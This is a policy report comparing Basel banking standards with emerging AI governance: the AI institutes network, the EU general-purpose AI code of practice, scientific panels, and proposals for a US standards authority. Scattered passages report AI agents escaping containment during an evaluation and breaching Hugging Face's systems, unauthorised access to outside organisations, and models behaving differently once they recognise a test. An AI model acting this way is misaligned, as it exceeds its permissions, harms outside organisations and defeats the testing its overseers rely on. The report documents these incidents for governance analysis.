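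The imaginary Brazilian loan shows why this mattered. The Committee had considered simply separating domestic from foreign borrowers, but it chose OECD membership as the dividing line after banks in its own member countries overwhelmingly asked for a defined group of creditworthy countries. The most important argument, in the Committee's account, was that European Community states had committed to treating claims on one another's governments and banks alike. The OECD line was convenient for the members, but a long-term loan to a sound bank in a poor country now required five times as much capital as one to a shaky bank in a rich country.

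OECD membership was also a poor guide to risk. South Korea joined in December 1996, which cut the risk weight on long-term loans to its banks from 100 to 20 per cent. A year later the country needed an emergency loan from the International Monetary Fund.

The Committee admitted new members in 2009 and 2014, including China, India and Brazil, and it consults other supervisors through a standing group. South Africa is still the only African country with a seat.

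The financial crisis of 2008 damaged the Committee's reputation more than complaints about membership had. The American investment bank Lehman Brothers reported a core capital ratio of about 11 per cent a few days before it went bankrupt. Banks had also learned to exploit the weights. Under American rules from 2002, highly rated mortgage-backed securities had a weight of 20 per cent, while the mortgages themselves had a weight of 50 per cent. A bank that replaced $100 million of home loans with such securities cut its required capital from $4 million to $1.6 million, although it still depended on people paying their mortgages.

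The 1988 Accord also required no capital for promises to lend that lasted a year or less. Banks used these promises to support separate companies that held mortgage securities. When those companies could no longer borrow from anyone else, the banks had to fund them.

In the Committee's defence, American commercial banks had not yet adopted its second package, Basel II, when the crisis began. The Committee had also warned in 1988 that capital ratios alone could mislead. Still, the exemption for short-term promises was in the original Accord. A common standard also spreads its mistakes, since banks everywhere may buy the same asset if the rules require little capital against it. Similarly, AI developers who all prepare for the same safety test could miss the same danger.

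### Waiting for the Americans

After the crisis the Committee wrote a third package, Basel III, and published the last parts in 2017–19. Countries were supposed to have these parts in force from January 2023. The Committee found that by 30 September 2026 three quarters of member jurisdictions had published their rules for them, but only 47 per cent had fully implemented them. The new credit-risk rules were in force in about 85 per cent of jurisdictions, and the market-risk rules, which cover trading losses, in just over 40 per cent. These figures give every jurisdiction equal weight, so the United States counts the same as Argentina.

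The United States still had no final rules at the beginning of December 2026. American regulators had issued new proposals on 19 March after nearly three years of controversy (Freshfields, *Basel III Endgame, Take Two*). The first draft, from 2023, would have raised big banks' capital requirements by up to 20 per cent. The new one would lower them by about 5 per cent, according to Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026), which calls this a major victory for the banks after heavy lobbying. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*).

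Banks were still trying to change the treatment of credit lines they can cancel at any time, such as unused credit card limits. The 1988 Accord required no capital for these. Portfolio reports that the American proposal would require capital against 10 per cent of the unused amount, because regulators doubt that banks would cancel the lines in a crisis.

Other governments have been watching Washington. The EU has applied Basel III since January 2025, except for the market-risk rules, according to The Brussels Times' *EU adjusts Basel III rules to prevent market distortions for European banks*. It had already postponed those rules by two years, and in 2026 the European Commission decided to delay their full effect by another three, until the end of 2029. The Commission wanted to see first what the United States and Britain would do, according to Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework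 by three years, awaiting US, standards*. Britain's version starts in January 2027, according to KPMG, but banks that want to use their own models for market risk must wait until 2028. The Bank of England said this would allow time for "greater clarity to emerge in other jurisdictions", as GlobalCapital's *UK is wise to be a follower on regulation* reports.

Another dispute is over the output floor, which limits how far a bank can reduce its capital requirement by using its own risk models. *Europe's next chore* (Wilkes, 2026) describes how American rejection of the floor left the EU with difficult decisions.

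In the 1980s, the fear of losing business to lightly regulated rivals pushed supervisors towards a common rule. The same fear now gives them a reason to wait, because nobody wants to apply a rule strictly when the largest financial market may weaken it. A common AI rule would face the same problem if the United States delayed it.

The Committee can do little about delays except publicise them. It reviews each member's rules against its standards and publishes a grade on a four-step scale. The reviews cover jurisdictions with 90 per cent of the world's banking assets, according to the Committee's *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments* (2025). Britain received the second-highest grade, "largely compliant", on two standards in December 2025, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025). In 2014 reviewers graded the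 EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", partly because the EU exempted banks from a capital charge on many derivatives contracts with ordinary companies. The EU kept the exemption. The Committee does not expect to publish its reviews of how the EU and the United States have implemented the newest risk weights until the second quarter of 2029.

Basel standards leave governments considerable room to delay and dilute them. But most members have put most of the package into law, which is far more than anyone has achieved with a voluntary AI standard.

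### Three models for the AI institutes

The closest AI counterpart to the Basel Committee is a network of government testing institutes. Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023 to test frontier models and study their risks, and other governments followed.

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposed three ways for these institutes to help set standards. One was to work within the small group of like-minded governments that had signed a declaration on AI at a summit in Seoul that May. According to the paper, this group could agree on safety thresholds for frontier models. The paper rated the option high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy, because China and others might reject standards set by a small group of rich countries.

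Adding China would raise the forum's legitimacy to medium and lower its speed to medium. The paper recommended this forum for subjects that could build trust between the United States and China, such as incident response plans. The institutes could also advise their countries' delegates to the ISO and IEC committee on AI, which then had 39 participating members. This was the most inclusive option, but the paper described it as slow and short of technical expertise.

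The proposal treated the three options as compatible. It also identified an obstacle to the first option: most institutes would need wider mandates and more staff before they could set standards together.

Governments formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The membership is close to the small group in the proposal, but it includes Kenya and has no separate seats for Germany and Italy. China is not a member. The network has not adopted safety thresholds, and it no longer describes its purpose in terms of safety.

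### What the network has agreed

For the network's launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes jointly tried out common testing methods on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, partly to learn how much small differences in procedure changed the results. Joint exercises in 2025 covered several languages and then AI agents, including whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. None of these exercises checked whether a developer or government was following a rule.

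In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents this as a renewed focus on long-term priorities, while MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) drew attention to the removal of the word "safety". Two leading members had already changed their names that year, Britain's to the AI Security Institute (AISI) and America's to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

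The new name describes the network's output fairly well. Its first guidance on best practice, completed in July 2026, covers automated tests of language models. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes this guidance as mainly for independent evaluators. They should define what a test is supposed to measure, choose a suitable benchmark, adjust the prompts and settings until the model shows what it can do, and keep good records. If two institutes do this the same way, they can compare their results.

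The guidance falls well short of a safety standard. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), an Australian government summary, it does not cover tests of AI agents, adversarial tests, studies of how much a model helps people do dangerous things, or how to interpret results. Two institutes could therefore follow it fully, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model was safe to release. The Basel Committee, by contrast, agreed on a minimum capital ratio of 8 per cent as well as a method for measuring a bank's assets.

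The omission of agents looks especially serious because, in the month the guidance came out, OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation and reached Hugging Face's systems. Network members plan further guidance with particular attention to agents. They have also started to discuss harder questions, such as how much evaluators should disclose. The Canadian institute argues that evaluators should publish their methods but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or bypass a model's safeguards.

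### Two panels that may not prescribe

Governments have also asked scientists to establish what is known about AI, but not to write rules. The countries at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which is chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. A panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organizations gave advice, but the writers control the text.

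The report summarises evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well the safeguards work. It makes no policy recommendations, but some of its findings bear directly on standards. The 2026 edition found that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a model could behave well in a required safety test and differently afterwards.

The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in their personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Secretary-General proposed the members after an open call for candidates, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

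The Panel must produce an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. According to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), the Panel reports to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN's political talks on the subject, which first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in May 2027. The Panel can still speak bluntly about events. Biometric Update quotes it as calling the Hugging Face incident "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a path to losing control of AI.

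The ban on recommendations lets governments that disagree about regulation accept the same account of the evidence. But unlike the scientists who advise Codex, the AI panels are not allowed to propose limits, and there is no commission of governments to adopt them. With two panels, governments could also pick the scientists they prefer, as the EU did in the ractopamine dispute when it relied on its own food-safety agency.

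The panels' work could still help determine what a rule requires. The AI Act, for example, demands state-of-the-art tests. If both panels reported that a certain kind of test no longer worked because models could recognise it, a developer would have trouble defending it as state of the art.

### Powers at home

A bank needs a licence to operate. Its supervisor can inspect its books, order it to raise more capital, stop it from paying dividends and, in the worst case, close it. Members of the Basel Committee had powers like these before they agreed on a capital ratio, but they lacked a common way to use them.

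By contrast, when the AI institutes agree on a test method in Seoul, most of them can recommend it at home but cannot require anyone to use it. AISI tests frontier models before release because the developers let it, and it cannot block a release. CAISI also relies on voluntary agreements with companies. The wider mandates that the 2024 proposal called for would have to come from governments and parliaments.

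It may be too early to judge the network by this comparison, because the Basel Committee existed for fourteen years before it produced the Accord and the network is only two years old. It might also be sensible to develop reliable tests before giving anyone the power to enforce them. But the institutes have a harder measurement problem than bank supervisors had in 1988. The supervisors could calculate a ratio from existing accounts, while nobody has comparable data on a model's dangerous abilities.

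Members of the two networks also describe their roles differently. Basel members promise to promote global financial stability "and not solely national interests". NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, called the AI network's consensus so far preliminary and said that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests". NIST may only be more candid than Basel members, given how they have treated their own deadlines. But its statement suggests that the United States would not feel bound by a common threshold that its companies disliked.

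The EU is the main exception among the network's members because the European Commission's AI Office, which represents it, can demand information from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine developers who break the rules. If the Commission accepted the network's test methods as the state of the art, advisory guidance from ten members would start to matter legally to companies that want to sell models in Europe.

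## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The duty to run state-of-the-art tests comes from Article 55 of the AI Act, which the European Parliament and the EU's member governments adopted in 2024. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* explains that the article also requires developers to assess and reduce "systemic risks", roughly the large-scale harms that only the most capable models could cause. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

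The European Union has a legislature, which the world as a whole does not, but its legislators required testing without describing any tests. They left the details to outside experts, who could revise a protocol much faster than a parliament can amend a statute.

### Three ways to spell out a duty

Since the 1980s, EU legislators have set out what products such as toys and lifts must achieve, and the Commission has asked a European standards body to work out how. For AI, the standards bodies are mainly CEN and its electrical counterpart CENELEC, which are private associations of national standards organisations. If the Commission accepts their text, it publishes a reference in the EU's Official Journal, and the text becomes a harmonised standard. Anyone who follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators must assume they comply with the law unless someone shows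 otherwise. Article 40 of the AI Act extends this presumption to general-purpose models (*Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, ai-act-law.eu).

Under the European Commission's *Article 41*, the Commission can also adopt its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies refuse its request, deliver late or produce something inadequate, and no suitable standard is expected soon. Following these specifications gives a developer the same presumption of conformity. A developer that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

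Codes of practice are the third and weakest option. The Commission's AI Office invites developers and others to help draw one up. Under the Act's *Article 55*, developers can rely on a code to show compliance only "until a harmonised standard is published". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, makes explicit that a code gives no presumption of conformity. It also removed the Commission's power to approve codes by a formal implementing act, on the ground that texts with such limited legal effect did not need such approval.

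Suppose two developers run identical tests on similar models, one under a harmonised standard and the other under a code. If the Commission thought the tests inadequate, it would have to rebut a legal presumption that the first developer had complied. The second developer would have no such presumption, but could cite its adherence to the code as good evidence of compliance.

### How the code came about

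The AI Office began the drafting in September 2024. According to Akin Gump's *EU Takes Steps to Develop General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it set up four working groups and appointed their chairs and vice-chairs. One group covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered how to assess, reduce and manage serious risks. Nine chairs and vice-chairs, including Samwald and Bengio, were responsible for the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

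Technology's Legal Edge reports that nearly 1,000 people took part, including developers, academics, campaigners and government representatives. They could comment on the text, but there were too many of them to write it together, so the chairs had a good deal of power over the wording. The chairs circulated drafts in November, December and March. The March draft had 16 commitments for developers of the riskiest models, and the final version has ten. The chairs also dropped the numerical performance indicators they had planned to include.

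Developers complained that some drafts went beyond the Act, while campaign groups objected that developers had their own workshops with the chairs. The drafters missed the legal deadline of 2 May 2025, and the Commission published the code on 10 July, about three weeks before developers' obligations took effect.

Article 56, as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, allowed the Commission to impose common rules if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025. Developers who disliked the drafts therefore could not count on avoiding rules by waiting for the process to fail, which gave the AI Office leverage that the AI institutes lack.

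Some people have also worked on more than one of these texts. Yoshua Bengio chairs both the International AI Safety Report and one of the code's working groups. Anka Reuel, a vice-chair, co-wrote the paper on soft law with Wallach and Kaspersen, and Marta Ziosi, another vice-chair, led the study of California's law. Such overlap is to be expected in a new field with few specialists, but it makes agreement between the code and other expert texts weaker evidence than it looks.

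### What the safety chapter requires

The code has one chapter on transparency and one on copyright, both for developers of all general-purpose models. The longer safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A developer that signs this chapter must first write a framework explaining how it will manage these risks. For each model, it must then consider at least four dangers: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

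The developer must study each danger, including by testing the model, and compare the results with its own criteria for acceptable risk. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards, and it may have to hold the model back. It must also protect the model from theft and send the AI Office a report before putting the model on the market. The remaining commitments cover who in the company is responsible for what, how it reports serious incidents and which records it keeps.

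Independent outsiders should normally evaluate the model too. A developer can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early and could not find qualified evaluators. The second exception is understandable while few such evaluators exist, but developers could come to use it as an excuse to avoid outside evaluation.

The chapter's most important choice is to let each developer set its own criteria for acceptable risk. The code has no equivalent of the Basel Committee's 8 per cent capital requirement. Two companies can therefore both comply while one accepts considerably more danger than the other, although the AI Office may challenge either's reasoning. The drafters probably had little alternative, because nobody yet knows how to measure the risk of losing control of a model as a single number.

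### Signing, and refusing to sign

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the code adequate in August 2025. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, had announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign, because he thought the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

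Providers that refuse to sign the code keep all their duties under the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that they must show compliance by other adequate means and report their measures to the AI Office. They might provide a "gap analysis" comparing their measures with those in the code. They can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. The Commission promises to focus on whether signatories keep to the code.

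The code therefore affects companies that reject it. Meta is free to manage risk in its own way, but it may have to justify its approach by comparison with a code that it believes goes far beyond the Act. Its position resembles that of a country that sets a stricter food rule than Codex recommends. Meta's burden is heavier, though, because a non-signatory has to persuade the regulator, whereas the Appellate Body made the complaining country prove its case.

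Signing is also a limited commitment. Companies can withdraw at any time, and the AI Office said at the start that it would treat signatories who needed longer to carry out every measure as acting in good faith. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories that discusses how to apply the code consistently. This gives signatories some influence over how the code is interpreted. Meta is not on the taskforce because it did not sign.

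### The first requests for information

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 and include restricting a model's access to the market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that fines can reach 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million. A panel of 60 independent scientists supports the work, with the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate as lead scientific adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

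Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers before the AI Office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. He describes its earlier approach as very cooperative, but says it now expects companies either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If he is right, the Office is already using the code as a checklist even for companies that have not signed it.

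Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests, which it dates to 29 August. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and asked about security, independent evaluations and how they monitor models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the AI Office. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

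The safety requests followed two incidents that summer, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient. Both had also signed the code, but this did not spare them a formal inquiry after the incidents.

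Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, and the OpenAI agents escaped during an evaluation. But Article 55 requires developers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. The Commission could argue that a company already selling a model must control the dangers of testing it. That argument is weaker for a model the company has never sold. The code could not have settled this question, because it can only explain the Act's duties, not extend them to conduct the Act leaves out.

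### The standards that came too late

The code took less than a year to write. Work on the harmonised standards began earlier and has gone much more slowly. In May 2023, before the Act became law, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. These were for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or controls part of a medical device, and did not cover general-purpose models. The standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline.

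Their procedure is partly to blame. Experts nominated by national bodies negotiate a draft in a joint committee, the national bodies circulate it for public comment and vote on it, and the Commission checks the result before publishing a reference to it. The subject is also difficult. A standard for lifts can rely on decades of engineering, but researchers are still arguing about how to measure whether an AI system is robust. It is even harder to write requirements that an inspector can use to check whether a hiring tool respects fundamental rights.

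The legislators responded by postponing the duties. Under the European Union's amending regulation, the rules for most high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The regulation attributes the delay partly to late national authorities and partly to late standards, which a private committee with no power to change the law had not finished.

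Industry pressure probably contributed to the proposal too. Companies had been asking for lighter rules, and Sönke Lund, a lawyer interviewed in *Setting the standards for AI* (Mulrenan, 2026), saw the proposal as a response to that pressure. Amnesty International opposed it as part of an "unprecedented rollback" of online rights. The Commission might have shortened the delay by using its power to write common specifications, though it would have needed people able to write them.

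The AI Office avoided such a delay for general-purpose models by choosing a small group of drafters and giving national standards bodies no vote. This made the process faster, but the resulting code carries no presumption of conformity. The faster process still seems better for frontier models, because a standard that arrived in 2028 might describe tests that no longer worked.

### What a management certificate leaves out

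Companies that want a finished standard can already use ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard published in December 2023. It requires an organisation to adopt a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, train its staff, audit its own work and correct any problems it finds. An accredited auditor can then certify the organisation, as one did for Anthropic in January 2025.

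The auditor checks whether the company has these procedures and follows them. The standard does not require anyone to test a model to a set level, and it sets no limit on acceptable danger. A developer could assess a model's ability to help with biological weapons, record the risk, have the right executive accept it and keep the certificate. The certificate also can't show whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

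This is a limitation of the standard, but it is also one reason the text may last. A list of tests for frontier models would need constant revision, while a requirement to keep assessing risks can remain useful for several generations of models. The code's safety chapter is also partly a management standard, but it requires tests of particular models and reports on the results to a regulator as well.

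CEN and CENELEC began drafting a separate quality-management standard for the AI Act rather than simply copying ISO/IEC 42001, despite the advantages that ISO standards have in trade law. ISO/IEC 42001 starts from an organisation's own objectives and risks, whereas the Act is meant to protect the health, safety and rights of other people. For example, a bank may manage its own risks very well and still deny loans unfairly.

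### Who owns the text of the law

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice addressed whether a standard written by a private association is law if companies must in practice follow it. A builder had sued Irish Asphalt over crushed stone used under a youth centre in Dublin. The stone contained pyrite, which swelled and damaged the building. The case depended partly on a CEN standard for such stone, so the Irish Supreme Court asked the EU court whether it could interpret the standard.

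The judges held that they could interpret the harmonised standard because it was part of EU law. A private body had written it, but the Commission had requested it, supervised the process and published the reference that gave it legal effects. They also held that the presumption attached to the standard did not decide the dispute between buyer and seller. By the same logic, a developer that followed a harmonised AI standard might satisfy its regulator and still lose a lawsuit brought by a customer.

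The second case was about who may read these standards. CEN's members sell them, and the income helps pay for their work. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that publishes laws and standards online, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the Commission for copies of four standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the copyright holders' commercial interests. In March 2024 the Court ruled for the two groups. It found an overriding public interest in letting people read the standards for free, because they were part of EU law. It did not decide whether a standard can be under copyright.

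The standards bodies' worry is reasonable, because someone has to pay for the meetings. But charging people to find out what the law requires of them is hard to defend, and governments could fund the work directly if they value it.

The AI code avoids this problem because it is free to download, but its legal status is less certain. The Commission organised the drafting and judged the result adequate, as in the Dublin case, but it attached no presumption of conformity. The 2026 amendment's reference to "limited legal effect" gives a judge a further reason to treat the code as evidence of good practice and not as part of EU law.

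### California and Australia

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, refers to outside standards much more loosely. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company approaches incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law does not name any standard or presume that developers who follow one are in compliance. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

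The developer in effect decides what to incorporate. If it promises in its framework to follow ISO/IEC 42001 and then does not, it may break the law, even though the legislature never required that standard. A company can avoid this risk by promising less, but it has to do so publicly, where investors, customers and journalists may notice.

Australia intends to be stricter. On 10 November 2026 its government announced that it would legislate "Australian AI Standards" for all frontier AI companies operating in the country. According to the law firm Piper Alderman (2026), companies would have to keep their models secure, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and respond to updated standards as the technology changes. A new regulator would enforce these duties, with technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute.

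The announcement came with the results of a review into how an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government health website. The announcement includes no draft law, start date or threshold for deciding which companies would be covered, and it does not specify who would write the updated standards. Parliament could let the regulator adopt standards from abroad, but Australia would then have to choose whose. If Australia writes its own instead, companies might face another set of tests that differ slightly from Europe's.

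### An international standard in practice?

The code has a fairly good claim to be an international standard in practice, since nearly all the leading American developers have signed at least its safety chapter. But many of them would have to meet the same duties in Europe even if they had not signed. The claim would be stronger if developers followed the code where EU law did not require it, or if other governments used it to judge developers' conduct.

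There is some reason to expect the code to improve safety outside Europe, because a developer usually trains one model and sells it in many countries. If it protects that model from theft to satisfy the AI Office, customers in Brazil benefit as well, and it would make little sense to run a less careful evaluation for them. This spillover should be stronger for safety than for labels or paperwork, which companies can easily vary by country. Still, a Brazilian regulator does not receive the reports that companies send to the AI Office. Companies can also keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024.

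The evidence about other governments is weaker. Marc Rotenberg, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy in Washington, told Mulrenan that Peru and Vietnam were among many countries that had based laws on the AI Act. South Korea's law shares many of the Act's features. However, these countries borrowed the Act's general structure, such as its grading of systems by risk, rather than the code's tests and reports. Lund thinks the EU's influence is weakest in the United States and China, where it matters most.

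Australia's six duties closely resemble the code's commitments, but Piper Alderman traces each duty to a recommendation by an Australian parliamentary committee. The similarity may also have an older source. Before the AI Office appointed the code's chairs, sixteen AI companies had promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. Some of the code's requirements were therefore existing industry practice, which the chairs wrote down, extended and made harder to abandon.

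For now, the code is best understood as a European text with unusually wide acceptance among American companies. Much of its influence comes from the fines companies can face under the Act, and it has no legal force of its own outside the EU. The AI Office must review it at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. Companies, including those that found the first version too strict, will then be free to sign or decline any updated version.

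## The companies' plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The EU's code of practice explains a duty that legislators have already imposed. Congress has imposed no comparable duty on American developers, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan to create a body that would write standards before any such law is passed. They took the idea from the way American stockbrokers regulate themselves.

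### How brokers police themselves

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry runs or funds to set and police rules for its members. It is a private non-profit company that supervises more than 3,000 brokerage firms. The firms pay for it through fees, but people from outside the industry outnumber those from inside on its board.

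FINRA cannot make an important rule alone. Its staff draft the rule, the board approves it, and FINRA files it with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. The SEC publishes the rule for comment and approves it if it is consistent with federal law. The decision normally takes 45 days after publication, but a disputed rule can take eight months. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

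FINRA's examiners inspect member firms, and its hearing panels can fine, suspend or expel them. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. Expulsion is a serious threat because federal law requires FINRA membership of nearly every firm that trades securities for the public.

Government supervision also helps to keep the arrangement lawful. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The judges thought a private body probably could not lawfully use such power unsupervised. A purely voluntary club can expel members more freely, but they lose much less when expelled.

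FINRA has missed serious misconduct. Bernard Madoff belonged to FINRA and its predecessor while he ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, and their examiners inspected his brokerage without finding the fraud. FINRA officials later explained that he ran it through his investment-advice business, which they had no authority to examine.

### Hassabis's proposal

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The US government would establish the body, whose staff would devise tests for frontier models and run them with federal agencies and national laboratories. Industry would pay most of the cost, which would be substantial because the body would need a lot of computing power and would have to compete with AI companies for staff.

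The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis wanted independent members to hold a majority and hoped the body would be working by the end of the year.

At first, developers would voluntarily share a model up to 30 days before release. Testers would check whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tried to deceive people or bypass its safeguards. Once the tests proved reliable, passing them would become a condition of releasing a frontier model in the United States. The body would define "frontier" by benchmark scores, so a weaker model from a start-up would be exempt, while a sufficiently capable Chinese or open model could fall under the rules.

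Developers would help design the first tests. Hassabis wants the body to write its own secret tests later, since a company that knows the questions can train its model to answer them. He would have the body update the tests perhaps every three months and let it coordinate a slowdown if the dangers became serious enough.

That timetable fits badly with FINRA's procedure. If a government supervisor had to approve each new test, some tests would be out of date before anyone could use them. The supervisor would more likely approve general rules and leave the tests to the staff, who would then hold much of the real power, because changing a test's pass mark can matter more than rewriting a rule.

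A check shortly before release would also miss the development period, a gap similar to the one that helped Madoff. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, while the company was still working on its models, so a body that checks only finished models would not have been monitoring them.

### Amodei's agency and OpenAI's technical standards

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers a public authority. In an essay of 10 June, he argued for compulsory tests by qualified outsiders and an agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. He based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft.

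Anthropic (2026) supplied the details in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have to publish a risk report every six months and notify the agency of critical incidents within 15 days. An independent evaluator would examine their models and publish an opinion on the report. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

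Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes Amodei as wanting the agency to have blocking power from the first day. Anthropic's own text is more cautious, presenting several options and saying that policymakers could start with a lighter one. Under one option, the agency could act only on listed failings, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own view of the danger. Under another, it would have to go to court.

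An agency with this power would still depend on industry. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, partly because they knew the aircraft best. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

OpenAI has made several proposals of differing strength. In June it published a plan for a federal framework in which outside evaluators would test models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that these evaluators could not block a model's release. In July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a US-led forum that would certify countries and companies and could deny those that did not comply access to frontier models and markets.

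OpenAI's milder September proposal asked the United States to lead other countries in developing technical standards for measuring what models can do, overseeing automated AI research and reporting incidents. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that these standards would not automatically create licences, compulsory reviews or approvals. Governments could decide whether to adopt them as law. For example, if Japan and Britain used the same severity scale for incidents, officials in one country could understand a report from the other, but each government would still choose whether to make companies report.

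In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, called for mandatory national regulation and wrote that industry-led standards would complement it. He also promised to work on such standards "with or without government support".

### From a federal plan to a private one

The large developers already had a joint organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023 to work out good safety practice. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes technical reports and helps its members exchange information about threats, but it does not decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

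On 24 September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies wanted to launch a new body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the plan. Stan, who summarised the story for another outlet, noted that her publication had not verified it.

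Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* lists the functions under discussion. The authority would support outside organisations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting incidents and set qualifications for auditors. It would also define what the companies' existing safety promises require in practice. This could be its most useful job, because a promise to test "thoroughly" means little until someone specifies which tests are required.

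The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members thought CAISI, the federal testing centre, lacked the resources to do the job properly. The group had also not settled membership or enforcement powers, so the plan still lacked the most important part of the FINRA model.

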